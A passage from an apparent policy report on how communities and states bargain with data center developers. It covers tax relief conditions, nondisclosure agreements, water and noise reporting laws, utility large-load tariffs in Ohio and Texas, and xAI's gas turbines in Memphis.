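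A host that grants tax relief year by year can also enforce promises by withholding the next installment, without first winning a lawsuit. El Paso and Warrenton use this power to enforce promises about jobs and could have used it for noise or water. Canceling a whole agreement is much harder. The *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* from New Jersey's economic development agency (NJEDA) reports that El Paso's council rejected an attempt in 2026 to end its deal with Meta, despite opposition to the deal over water and air quality.

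### State tax relief and its conditions

A data center may receive large state tax breaks even if its city grants no abatement. Ten of the 20 states that disclose the cost of their data-center programs each give up more than $100 million a year, according to Good Jobs First figures cited in the Federation of American Scientists memo. The memo puts Virginia's cost at nearly $1 billion a year, well below LeRoy's more recent figure of $1.9 billion. Exempting $1 billion of servers from a 6% sales tax costs a state $60 million, three times what Lancaster expects to receive from its agreement. States that attach conditions to these exemptions would have far more leverage than most local governments have.

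Many existing conditions concern the size of the investment. In 2025, for example, Kansas passed a 20-year exemption for data centers with more than $250 million in capital costs. A company can meet that requirement by buying expensive chips, regardless of how it treats its neighbors.

Pennsylvania asks for more under its GRID standards, which offer faster permits and other benefits to developers that pay the full cost of the transmission upgrades they need, notify local governments and hold public meetings. According to Schmidt, the standards also require at least 200 construction jobs, 50 new jobs after four years and pay of at least 125% of the statewide wage. Governor Josh Shapiro has since announced an order that makes certain state tax incentives conditional on information about energy costs, community engagement, jobs and environmental protection. On December 4, 2026, Amazon agreed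 to meet his requirements for its projects in three northeastern counties, and QTS also agreed, according to Jad (2026) in *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro’s data center requirements*.

Higher power bills are a local harm, so the transmission rule could help residents directly. But the numerical targets Schmidt lists all concern jobs and pay. A company may also be able to satisfy an order for information about environmental protection by submitting a document, whereas it would need quieter machines to meet a noise limit. A state could instead renew the exemption each year only for sites that had stayed within published limits on noise and water.

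Two of New Jersey's state incentive programs generally require projects costing $10 million or more to sign a community benefits agreement with the city or county. In August 2026 the state issued guidance on such agreements for data centers, and it now helps municipalities interpret developers' estimates of water use, grid demand and tax revenue. A town without an engineer could benefit greatly from that help if it asks before approving the zoning.

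Schmidt favors conditions over refusal because she expects moratoriums to send investment elsewhere. Strict conditions could have the same effect if neighboring states offered the same exemption without conditions. But companies facing local opposition have started to offer concessions. The Associated Press' *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026) reports that some promise to accept fewer tax breaks, which suggests that at least some projects can go ahead with less tax relief.

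The Federation of American Scientists recommends that every tax exemption include a chance to renegotiate after five years, because property values could rise and staffing could fall. Several of the ten hosts have committed for much longer. Festus promised equipment tax relief for 25 years, and El Paso's rebates could run for 35. If operators replace their chips about every four years, both cities will eventually be giving tax relief on equipment that has not been designed yet.

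## Records of secrecy and resource reporting at data centers

A published agreement lets residents see what a developer promised, but officials have usually settled the terms by the time it is published. Until then, people who want to know how much water a data center will use, or which company will run it, depend on what local officials are allowed to disclose. After the site opens, the public depends on what the operator or the water utility must report.

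The fracking and mine-safety studies suggest that a disclosure rule works better if it identifies the site and its operator and if someone other than the operator measures the harm. Disclosure also needs to come before the vote, because residents can't use a fact they learn afterward to refuse a project or win better terms.

### Secrecy in Louisiana

Applied Digital, a Dallas-based developer, is building a 300-acre data center campus near Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people. The following dates come from an NPR story, Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Officials at the state's economic development agency signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with the company in December 2024. Members of the local board that negotiated the deal signed more in January 2026, and the board approved the project on April 23, in a public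 meeting with little discussion. The state announced it in May. Residents questioned the company at a town hall in June, 18 months after the first NDAs, and by August earthmovers were clearing the site.

The NDAs used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". At least five state senators and the local tax assessor also signed them. Residents had heard rumors in late 2025, but the officials they asked either stayed silent or said the details were confidential. At the town hall, officials and company representatives said an outside firm's study had found negligible environmental effects, then admitted they would not release it. Residents therefore could not check the study's assumptions about water or compare its forecasts with later results.

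A developer can also hide its land purchases by buying through a shell company, a company with an unfamiliar name and no other business. A neighbor who looks up the deed finds only the shell company's name.

NDAs can also keep information from officials. In Columbiana, Alabama, the mayor signed one with a developer without consulting the city council, according to SEJ's *An Alabama Mayor Signed an NDA With a Data Center Developer*. Type Investigations (2026) found that some Louisiana legislators signed general NDAs covering any project the state agency discusses with them. Many of them sit on committees considering bills that could benefit those projects, and they could not discuss the projects there if a colleague asked.

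### Developers' reasons

Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, told NPR that NDAs feel "sneaky to people" and that his main reason for using them is securities law. News of a large new campus could move a listed company's share price, and the NDA guards against an official trading on it and breaking insider-trading rules without realizing it. That risk ends once the company announces its plans publicly. Securities law is therefore a good reason to tell investors and residents at the same time, but not to wait until officials have approved the deal.

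The same company has managed with less secrecy elsewhere. *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (Beach, 2026) reports that one of the company's NDAs in the state lasted about six weeks, while the company worked out whether a project was viable, and ended when it entered permitting. A state senator still complained that people near the company's Harwood site learned of that project only six weeks before the planned groundbreaking.

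Developers also use secrecy to keep land prices down, since landowners may ask for more if they know a rich company needs their fields. But once a developer holds options on the whole site, secrecy does little more to limit its land costs.

Developers also want to protect the names of possible tenants, their financing and their engineering designs, according to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). An NDA could cover only financing and trade secrets, since a town can usually judge noise and water use without them. The tenant's name is a harder case because the town may need it to find out how the company has behaved elsewhere and whether it could pay for any damage. The developer should at least reveal the name before the vote.

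Of the reasons for secrecy, competition between hosts should worry them most. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's development agency, told Type Investigations that a company scouting several states doesn't want Louisiana and Mississippi to know what the other is offering. That secrecy protects the company's bargaining position and hurts both states. BMW's bluff in South Carolina depended on the same kind of secrecy. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project makes the same complaint about Amazon's 2018 search for a second headquarters, in which some bidders offered billions of dollars and none could see the others' terms.

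Bourgeois replies that NDAs make companies willing to involve more officials, and earlier. She also argues that communities that don't want data centers should zone against them in advance. This is sensible now that data centers are familiar, but it is less useful to a town that might accept one on good terms and needs the details to decide.

West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, shows that a large project can go ahead without NDAs. A company is building a $10 billion data center there, and the parish has posted the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the full contract on its website. The parish president would sign an NDA only to see proprietary information. Residents still worry about noise and water, but they know what tax relief the company received. This is only one case, and other developers might not accept such terms.

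### How common the secrecy is

The best count of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) is still from Virginia, where the sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found them in 25 of 31 cases. The AI Now Institute describes the 31 as localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center, while NPR calls them projects, but the share is high either way.

Elsewhere, reporters have done most of the counting of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Local officials signed NDAs for four of seven major data center projects pending in Wisconsin, according to a Wisconsin Watch investigation that WPR published. In Louisiana, records requests turned up at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, for data centers and other projects. No elected official had signed one with the state agency during the previous governor's last four years. These numbers are minimums because they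 leave out NDAs that nobody found. Investigators may also have looked first at places where they already suspected secrecy.

Officials were also secretive about the three Wisconsin projects without NDAs. In DeForest, they worked on a proposed $12 billion data center for months before announcing it. A ban on NDAs would not have changed this, because these officials were already free to speak and chose not to.

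Tax relief can stay hidden even after a project opens. Of the 36 states with incentive programs, only 11 name the companies that benefit, according to Good Jobs First. In the other 25, residents may be able to learn the program's total cost to the state but not how much a local data center receives, whereas an EITI report at least names each company.

### Laws and pledges against NDAs

Delaware has the clearest ban on nondisclosure agreements about data centers. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) stops state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing agreements that would deny the public information about data centers able to use 100 megawatts or more. The state House passed it by 37 votes to 3 in June (LegiScan, *DE SB312*, 2026), and an advocacy group's list of bills, *Legislative Advocacy* (2026), marks it as signed by the governor. *US lawmakers push for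 AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reports that lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced similar bills, but only Delaware's had cleared a legislature by August 21. The ban doesn't cover data centers below 100 megawatts, and it doesn't require anyone to publish information such as a water forecast.

Florida limits how long data center plans can stay confidential. Under the Florida Senate's bill text, a company can ask an economic development agency in writing to keep its plans confidential for 12 months. Agencies could previously extend this by another 12 months, but the 2026 law ended that extension for data centers, according to Karbowski (2026). Cities and counties can also sign nondisclosure agreements lasting up to 12 months (WUSF, 2026).

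A one-year limit on NDAs can easily be too long. In Boyce, a 12-month limit would have ended the state agency's NDAs in December 2025, four months before the vote, but would not have ended the local board's until nine months after it. A better rule would end confidentiality a fixed number of days before any vote, however long the talks had lasted.

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs on data center projects in August 2026, but only for agencies he oversees. The ban doesn't cover townships, which make many of the decisions that matter to neighbors. In Kline Township, for example, elected supervisors decide on an Amazon project if the planning commission recommends it (Spotlight PA, 2026). A state Senate committee has since approved a bill that would cover local governments too (*Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*). New Jersey's Senate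 passed a ban in October (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals*, 2026).

In September, North Dakota's Senate rejected a bill to ban nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) for data center and industrial projects (Erickson, 2026, *Bill banning data center & industrial project NDAs falls in the N.D. Senate*). It had the toughest penalty of the bills discussed here. A company that signed an NDA with an agency would have been unable to get a permit or zoning change from that agency, and could have lost a permit it already held. Governor Kelly Armstrong said that existing records law already stops officials from signing such agreements, and he and others objected to punishing a company for an official's violation. An industry representative warned that the state could unwind a finished deal over "a paperwork violation". The bill's sponsor answered that breaking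 the records law has very little consequence.

The bills in Michigan and Ohio would set a maximum fine of $1,000, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). That might deter a mayor, but it is too small to deter the developer of a $3.6 billion campus. Revoking a permit after construction could put hundreds of people out of work. A state could instead cancel the nondisclosure agreement and restart the public notice period. A three-month delay would cost a 100-megawatt data center about $178 million by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate, enough to make developers careful to comply.

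Some companies have voluntarily pledged to stop using NDAs. Saxena reports that Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using them with local governments, that Amazon followed in October, and that OpenAI made a similar pledge in November while keeping narrow protection for business information. The pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. For example, OpenAI's partners on a Wisconsin project have two confidentiality agreements with a state development agency. A law that binds officials avoids this gap because it applies whichever company asks them to sign.

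### What a yearly water total hides

Even when a data center's average water use is public, the figure can mislead, because water systems have to meet demand on the hottest day of the year, when data centers that cool by evaporation use far more water than on an average day. The ratio of hottest-day to average-day use, which engineers call the peaking factor, is 6 to more than 30 for data centers, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for other users, according to research reviewed in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026).

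Suppose a data center reports using 73 million gallons of water a year, an average of 200,000 gallons a day. Its town uses another 1.75 million gallons a day on average, and the town's treatment plant can deliver 5 million. Together they use 39% of the plant's capacity on an average day. On the hottest day, the town's use doubles to 3.5 million gallons, and the data center needs 2 million, ten times its average (a peaking factor of 10). The total is 5.5 million gallons, more than the plant can deliver. The limit is how fast the plant and pipes can treat and move water, so a full reservoir would not help.

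Akinade and colleagues measured the strain on local water supplies at ten American sites by dividing each data center's peak demand for evaporative cooling water by the amount its host utility can deliver on a peak day. The results ranged from 0.2% to 134%. At the site with the highest ratio, cooling the data center would take more water than the utility can supply to all its customers. The ten sites aren't a random sample, so we can't tell from them how common such cases are. Nationally, data centers may account for only about 1% of public water withdrawals by 2030.

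Data centers evaporate 70% to 90% of the water they take, compared with an average loss of 12% for public supplies, so they return little to the river for others to use. Cooling with air or a closed loop can avoid most of this loss but often takes more electricity, so a reporting rule should cover both water and electricity use.

In Georgia, experts at a half-day workshop in November 2025 wanted more public reporting of data centers' water use. Rogers, Ota and colleagues (2026) summarize the discussion in *The Infrastructure Equation* and cite an estimate that a data center could need up to a quarter of a local community's supply. They warn that developers often propose sites in clusters, and that small or aging city water systems come under strain first. The workshop took no measurements of its own, and a yearly report would not show the problem in the example above. Georgia would do better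 to publish each site's highest daily use next to the capacity of the plant that serves it.

### Who has to report what

By the end of July, state legislatures had enacted 47 data-center measures in their 2026 sessions, and 12 of them included data collection or a study (Bernard, 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*).

A Utah law requires operators of certain large data centers to report on water before construction and every year afterwards, according to Debtwire Municipals' *State-level data center acts 2026* (2026). Requiring a forecast before construction is especially useful because operators can still change the cooling system at that point.

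South Dakota's *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens* covers sites of 10 megawatts or more. The operator must send a water forecast to each local supplier, which decides whether it has enough. The law requires the forecast only before the data center starts operating, by which time the developer may already have built the cooling system. After that, the operator reports twice a year and the state publishes the figures, but the reports need to include only average use, not peak use. The law's best protection is a state board's power to limit how much water the data center takes, after providing for homes and essential services.

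Virginia has passed two useful laws. One requires water suppliers that already report to the state to include, starting in January 2027, the monthly volume of water they deliver to data centers. The figures come from the supplier rather than the data center operator, and monthly totals would at least show a rise in water use during a hot July. But the law lists data centers as a category of user, so a supplier that serves five of them might report one combined number.

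The second Virginia law requires a developer to assess noise at homes and schools within 500 feet before a locality approves a rezoning or special permit. Neighbors can use that forecast at the hearing, although it comes from the developer. A data center that local zoning allows by right needs neither approval, so its neighbors may get no assessment.

Oklahoma requires a developer to notify adjoining landowners and county commissioners within 60 days of buying land for a site that would use 75 megawatts or more. Failure to notify them carries a fine of $1,500 a day, according to Murphy, in *Ratepayer Protections Signed Into Law*. The notice should tell neighbors about the project before construction, but if the buyer is a shell company, they would still need to find out who is behind it.

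Reporting on power use is less developed. Arizona now requires certain utilities to file quarterly reports on new customers with very large, steady loads, but the reports go to the utilities' governing bodies. Nebraska has introduced annual reporting for large electricity users. The governor of Texas has promised to seek yearly reports on data centers' electricity and water use.

The European Union has a much broader scheme. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, a twentieth of South Dakota's threshold. Operators report figures such as energy use, water use and reuse of waste heat to a European database each year. Under the 2024 rules that set up the database, the public sees totals for each country and for the EU, but figures for individual sites stay confidential. The totals may help a government plan its power supply,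 but residents can't use them to check whether a nearby data center is wasting water.

None of these rules clearly meets all three conditions:

| Rule | Identifies the site and operator? | Who measures? | In time to affect a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's NDA ban | Lets officials name them | Nobody | Yes, if officials speak up |
| Oklahoma's land notice | Identifies the site; a shell company could hide the operator | Nobody | Usually, since it follows the land purchase |
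| Utah's water reports | Operators report; public access depends on the disclosure rules | Operator | Yes, for the forecast |
| South Dakota's water reports | Yes | Operator, with suppliers reviewing the forecast | Perhaps too late to change the design |
| Virginia's water reports | Perhaps only a combined figure | Water supplier | No, except for later expansions |
| Virginia's noise assessment | Yes | Developer | Yes, unless zoning allows the site by right |
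| EU database | Not to the public | Operator | No |

A state could meet all three by combining the best parts of these laws. The developer would publish a forecast of peak-day water use and noise at least 90 days before the vote. The water utility and an independent noise monitor would then publish the site's actual figures every month.

### Whether disclosure has changed anything

The American reporting laws are too new for a before-and-after study to have measured their effects. Europe's scheme is a little older, but researchers who can see only national totals can't tell whether the sites that had to report improved more than those that didn't. For now, the case for these laws depends on results from other industries and a few disputes over individual data centers.

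Google planned a data center in Uruguay that would have needed about two million gallons of drinking water a day. It switched to air cooling after public opposition and the country's worst drought in 70 years, according to Akinade and colleagues. The drought might have forced the change anyway, but opponents could hardly have objected to the water use without knowing the figure.

In Santiago, Chile, the government treated another Google data center's effect on water as a corporate secret. Residents went to court, and the court found that the government should have informed them, according to a campaigner quoted in ITPro's *More transparency needed on sprawling data center projects, activists claim*. The court partly overturned the permit in 2024, and Google had to revise its plans. Here the residents' power came from the court as well as from the information.

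Where no law requires data centers to report their resource use, residents may have to sue to get even a forecast of that use. Officials in Racine County, Wisconsin, released records of a Microsoft data center's expected water use only after a lawsuit, according to Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth*.

Virginia is a good place to test whether routine reporting helps. Water suppliers already have meter records from before January 2027. Researchers could collect them now and compare changes in peak summer water use at Virginia data centers with changes at similar sites in states that don't require reporting. They would need figures for each site, even if the state publishes only combined ones, and would have to allow for differences in weather and server workload. Because the new reports cover only water, researchers should also check whether the sites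 used more electricity or made more noise.

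## Utility filings and who pays for data-center power

How much a data center adds to its neighbors' electricity bills depends on how regulators divide the cost of the equipment that supplies it, so neighbors can't work out the increase from its published electricity use alone. Before a large data center opens, the utility may have to build a substation, power lines and sometimes power plants. The utility pays for them up front and, if the regulator agrees, recovers the money through customers' rates over many years. Rogers and colleagues warn that without clear rules, households and small businesses may help pay for equipment that mainly serves one industrial customer.

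### When the customer leaves early

The danger is greatest when a data center closes or uses far less power than its owner asked for. The utility is then left with a stranded cost, meaning money it spent on equipment that the intended customer no longer pays for.

Take an invented example that ignores interest. A utility spends $1 billion on equipment for one data center and plans to recover $100 million a year for ten years. The data center closes after year three, having paid $300 million. Who owes the remaining $700 million depends on the contract:

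| Contract | What the data center's owner still pays | What is left for others |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum payment | Nothing | $700 million |
| Ten-year minimum payment; owner can pay | $700 million | Nothing |
| Ten-year minimum payment; owner is bankrupt, with no collateral | Whatever the utility can recover in court | Up to $700 million |
| Ten-year minimum payment; owner is bankrupt, with $300 million in collateral | $300 million, from the collateral | Up to $400 million |

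The "others" are the utility's remaining customers, unless the regulator makes shareholders absorb the loss. If a million households had to cover the whole $700 million, each would pay $700. A new data center that took over the equipment would reduce the bill, but a host can't count on getting one.

Collateral matters most when the owner is a site company with few other assets. In that case, collateral protects the utility's other customers much as a cleanup bond protects a county.

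### AEP Ohio's tariff, clause by clause

AEP Ohio, a utility that serves Columbus and other parts of the state, has one of the best-known large-load tariffs. The state regulator ordered it on July 9, 2025, adopting a settlement between the utility, the regulator's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO, 2025). The regulator rejected a rival settlement that data-center companies supported.

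The tariff covers new data-center loads and expansions of more than 25 megawatts, according to EPRI, a power-industry research institute. Its central clause requires a data center to pay for a minimum share of the capacity it contracts for, up to 85% compared with 65% under the earlier tariff, according to the law firm Vorys. An operator that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40 could still have to pay for 85.

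New data centers rarely need full power on the first day, so the tariff gives them up to four years to reach it. Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* lists the steps as 50% of the contracted load in the first year, then 65%, 80% and 90%. The contract then runs for another eight years. The full twelve years cover about three generations of chips, so the operator can't threaten to leave each time it replaces them.

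The amount of collateral an operator must post depends on its finances. Vorys reports that the tariff requires more collateral from a company unless it has credit ratings of at least A- and A3 and holds more than ten times the required collateral in cash or similar assets. A large cloud company may meet these conditions, but a developer that has borrowed heavily to build one site probably won't.

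The exit clause lets an operator end the contract early by paying three years of minimum charges. According to Data Center Frontier, this option is available only after eight years, and an operator can avoid the fee by giving three years' notice.

These clauses protect other customers less when the utility takes longer to recover its costs. In the invented example, a data center that left after year eight would leave $200 million unpaid. The exit fee, three years of minimum charges at 85%, would be $255 million, more than enough to cover that. But utilities commonly recover the cost of power lines over several decades. If the utility spread the same $1 billion over 40 years, at $25 million a year, it would have recovered only $200 million by year eight. The exit fee would add about $64 million, leaving other customers or a new user of the line to pay the remaining $736 million.

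AEP Ohio had about 30 gigawatts of data-center power requests before the tariff applied and reported about 13 gigawatts a few months afterwards. This fall of more than half is close to the drop-off that Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported from industry insiders. The utility can now plan for demand that is more likely to arrive. But some of the missing projects may have moved to another utility or switched to generating their own power, and the drop in requests doesn't measure the tariff's effect on customers' bills.

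Manufacturers opposed the tariff. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) complains that neither the utility nor the regulator provided any analysis showing that minimum payments protect other customers. The association's expert witness testified that the tariff could instead "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers." The association also points out that AEP credited contract minimums with helping to raise its revenue. The complaint has some merit, because utilities earn a return on what they build, and a guaranteed customer makes it safer to build more. The objection would be stronger if the association had shown that other customers would do better without a minimum.

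### Texas makes it cheap to wait

In Texas, large users have requested far more power than the grid could serve. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had 438 gigawatts of large-load requests in June 2026, almost 90% of them from data centers, as Walton (2026) reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. By August the total was 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. ERCOT doesn't believe its own forecasts, which imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, and it blames premature requests, according to Cobler (2026) in *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. If utilities built for all of this demand, customers could pay for equipment meant for users that never existed.

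Texas's main law on the subject, Senate Bill 6, took effect in June 2025. It covers users with a peak demand of 75 megawatts or more and leaves many of the details to regulators, according to Balch's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules* (2025). The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted its connection rule on September 18, 2026, in a weaker form than it had proposed in March, as DiGangi reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026).

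Texas's March draft rule would have charged data centers a nonrefundable $50,000 per megawatt, or $5 million for a 100-megawatt project, and based study fees on project size. The final rule drops the per-megawatt charge and sets a flat $100,000 fee for the first grid study, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). That fee works out to $1,000 per megawatt for a 100-megawatt project but only $100 per megawatt for a 1,000-megawatt project, so it discourages the largest speculative requests least.

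The rule also lets a project fall 24 months behind schedule, up from six in the draft, before the utility has to report the project's unused capacity to ERCOT. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* reports that under the draft, a developer that withdrew or missed its deadlines would have lost 80% of the security left after the utility covered its costs. Under the final rule, the utility takes what the developer owes and returns the rest.

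A second Texas rule could make idle capacity much more expensive. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Rulemaking to Update Wholesale and IOU Retail Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), proposed in July, would start charging a large user as soon as power is available, even if the data center hasn't opened. The user would pay for a minimum amount of transmission capacity, fixed for 20 years. The charge would give a developer less reason to leave a connection unused for two years.

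The proposal would also change how Texas divides the cost of its high-voltage lines. Each utility's share now depends on its customers' demand at the monthly peaks of June, July, August and September. Large users that cut their demand at those peaks can avoid much of the cost, and others then pay more. The proposal would use the peak half hour of every month, and the minimum charge would limit what a company could save by avoiding the peaks. Neighbors could benefit too, because data centers would have less reason to run their backup generators on hot afternoons, as they may do now to avoid a summer peak.

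Neither rule fully settles who pays for the wider grid. Texas would make a data center pay for the wires that connect it, but *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* (Masum, 2026) describes the cost of strengthening the rest of the network as an open question. The commission asked for comments on whether connection costs should include larger transmission projects that ERCOT recommends to serve a particular user.

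Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the connection queue in August 2026, and Texas paused new data-center connections. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). An audit can remove fake projects once, but developers could fill the queue with them again if joining stays cheap.

### Federal orders and company pledges

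Outside Texas, the federal government has more influence over these costs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, while states decide how to divide costs among retail customers. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC to consider rules for connecting large users.

On June 18, 2026, FERC (2026) issued an order on large loads to PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., along with orders to other regional operators. The orders require each operator to justify its terms or reform them, rather than imposing a single national tariff, according to Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). The law firm expects this approach to produce changes with less litigation than a national rule would. But protection for households will then vary by region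 and by state.

An earlier order dealt with data centers that connect directly to an existing power plant. If the plant serves the data center instead of the grid, other customers may need new lines to replace its power. The plant's owner must pay for those upgrades and keep supplying the grid until they are ready, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

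Companies have also promised to pay the cost of serving their data centers. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover that cost. In March, several of the largest AI and cloud companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. In Texas, a growing group of operators, including Skybox Datacenters and Mara, has committed to standards set by Governor Abbott (Patel 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*).

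These promises make it harder for a company to publicly oppose a strict tariff, and a state regulator could quote them at the next hearing. But households can't enforce them, and each pledge applies only to the company that made it. A developer that builds before finding a tenant may not have made one.

### Have data centers raised household bills?

A large new customer can raise or lower other people's rates. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million and sells 5 million megawatt-hours a year, so it must charge an average of $100 per megawatt-hour to cover them. A data center then buys another 1 million megawatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $40 million to the utility's annual costs, the average falls to $90, because the old costs are spread over more sales. If serving it adds $160 million, the average rises to $110. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would save $100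 in the first case and pay $100 more in the second.

Recent history looks more like the first case. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. In North Dakota, demand rose by nearly 40%, partly because of data centers, and inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell. However, the study covers all demand growth, not only growth from data centers, and low prices may attract data centers rather than result from them. Many utilities also had spare capacity in those years, and the benefit could disappear when they have to build more.

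*Tailored for Scale* (2025), a study Amazon commissioned from the consultancy E3, also found a benefit, concluding that the Amazon data centers it examined paid utilities more than it cost to serve them. Well-designed rates can produce that result, but findings from a few sites examined by the customer's own consultant can't be generalized to the industry.

The evidence of higher costs is strongest in PJM's capacity market, which pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 the next year and $329 the year after. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated that data centers accounted for $23.1 billion of the cost of three auctions, nearly half the total. This includes data centers that PJM only expected, so households may be paying for some that nobody will build. The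 monitor made its estimate by simulating the auctions without data centers, but power-plant owners might have bid differently if demand had been lower.

The cost of new lines is a separate problem. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists found in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states had passed more than $4 billion in data-center connection costs to all their customers in 2024. Data centers, as customers, pay part of that sum, so the figure overstates the cost to households. A tariff can still keep these costs from being passed to other customers, because a regulator can assign the cost of a particular line to the customer that needs it.

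A tariff like AEP Ohio's does little about market prices. AEP Ohio is in PJM, so a household in Columbus faces the higher capacity price even if every local data center pays for its own substation. Regulators could instead require new data centers to bring new power supply or to cut their demand at peak times. Senate Bill 6 in Texas moves toward the second option by creating an ERCOT program to manage large users' demand.

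Virginia's audit commission, JLARC, found in 2024 that the state's data centers were paying the full cost of their service under existing rates. It still forecast that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040. The two findings are compatible because a data center can pay its share of current costs and still create a need for new power plants.

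### Gas turbines in Memphis

A company that doesn't want to wait for the grid can generate its own power, usually with natural gas. This spares other customers the cost of a new line but puts a power plant next to the data center's neighbors. Strict tariffs could make the problem worse by giving developers another reason to avoid the grid.

The best-known case is Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024 in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis, Tennessee. The grid couldn't yet supply all the power xAI wanted, so the company brought in portable gas turbines. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had heavy industry nearby. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde.

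In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, published aerial pictures of 35 turbines at xAI's site. The turbines could produce about 420 megawatts in total, and thermal images suggested that 33 were running. None had an air permit. County officials had treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without one, but the law center argued that federal law required a permit before xAI turned them on.

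The county health department approved a permit for 15 turbines that July, limiting them to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The law center had estimated that all 35 turbines, without the same controls, could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons. These figures are calculated potential emissions, and the permit covers fewer turbines, but the difference is large enough that the timing of a permit matters. Residents had lived beside the turbines for about a year before the limit applied.

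Measurements of the air are less conclusive. The city commissioned tests in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but the tests covered only two days and left out ozone. University of Tennessee researchers found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen 79% since xAI arrived, according to *Time*. Peak levels can rise sharply while the average barely changes, and satellites also measure air above the level where people breathe. Neither study can establish whether anyone became ill. Continuous monitoring on nearby streets, begun before the turbines started running, would have been far more useful.

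The NAACP, a civil rights organization, announced in June 2025 that it intended to sue xAI under the Clean Air Act, and when the county issued a permit, opponents appealed it. xAI then installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center, and in February 2026 the NAACP gave notice of another lawsuit there. The legal pressure may have helped bring the Memphis turbines under a permit, but it didn't stop xAI from using the same approach a few miles away.

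A host can avoid this sequence by making zoning approval conditional on an air permit for every turbine, including temporary ones. Otherwise, a developer can install the turbines first and use their power for months while residents pay lawyers to challenge them.

### Railways, ports and power plants at mines

Remote mines often need a railway, a port and a power plant before they can sell anything. A mining company that builds them itself controls the timetable, but other companies may then have to build their own. In the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, BHP and Rio Tinto had private railways. Fortescue, a newcomer, began seeking access to them in 2004 and spent years in tribunals and courts, but built its own line in the meantime.

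Guinea took a different approach at Simandou, where two mining groups and the government share a railway more than 600 kilometers long. Two separate lines would have taken more farmland and cut through more villages. Sharing is one of the few ways to reduce the damage from infrastructure without reducing output, though a shared railway still does some harm.

In *The Power of the Mine* (2015), a World Bank study of sub-Saharan Africa, Banerjee and colleagues argue that a mine's steady payments can make it possible to finance a power plant that also supplies nearby towns. American data centers offer less of this benefit, since their neighbors already have electricity. But a line that ends at one isolated campus may have no other use, so a utility has a better chance of replacing a customer that leaves if it builds the substation where factories or other data centers can use it.

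Mining companies also sign take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay for space on a railway or at a port whether or not they use it. AEP Ohio's 85% minimum works similarly. Eight mining companies signed such contracts to finance Wiggins Island, a coal terminal in Queensland, Australia. Coal prices then fell, several of the companies failed, and the rest had to pay more to cover the shortfall.

The Wiggins Island contracts specified in advance who would pay if a coal company went bankrupt, and the loss fell on the other coal companies. A state could write the same rule into a large-load tariff. If a data center failed and its collateral didn't cover the stranded cost, the other data centers on the tariff would pay the rest before any household did. They would then have good reason to object when a utility proposed to build a billion-dollar connection for a developer with no tenant.

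## Case histories of national governments bargaining over mines and data centers

Unlike a county or a utility regulator, a national government can rewrite the tax law, ban exports, take a share of the company or negotiate with other governments. Four mining countries used these tools, with very different results. Governments that host data centers now use some of these tools too, but the chips inside are subject to American law.

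### Botswana waits for De Beers to need something

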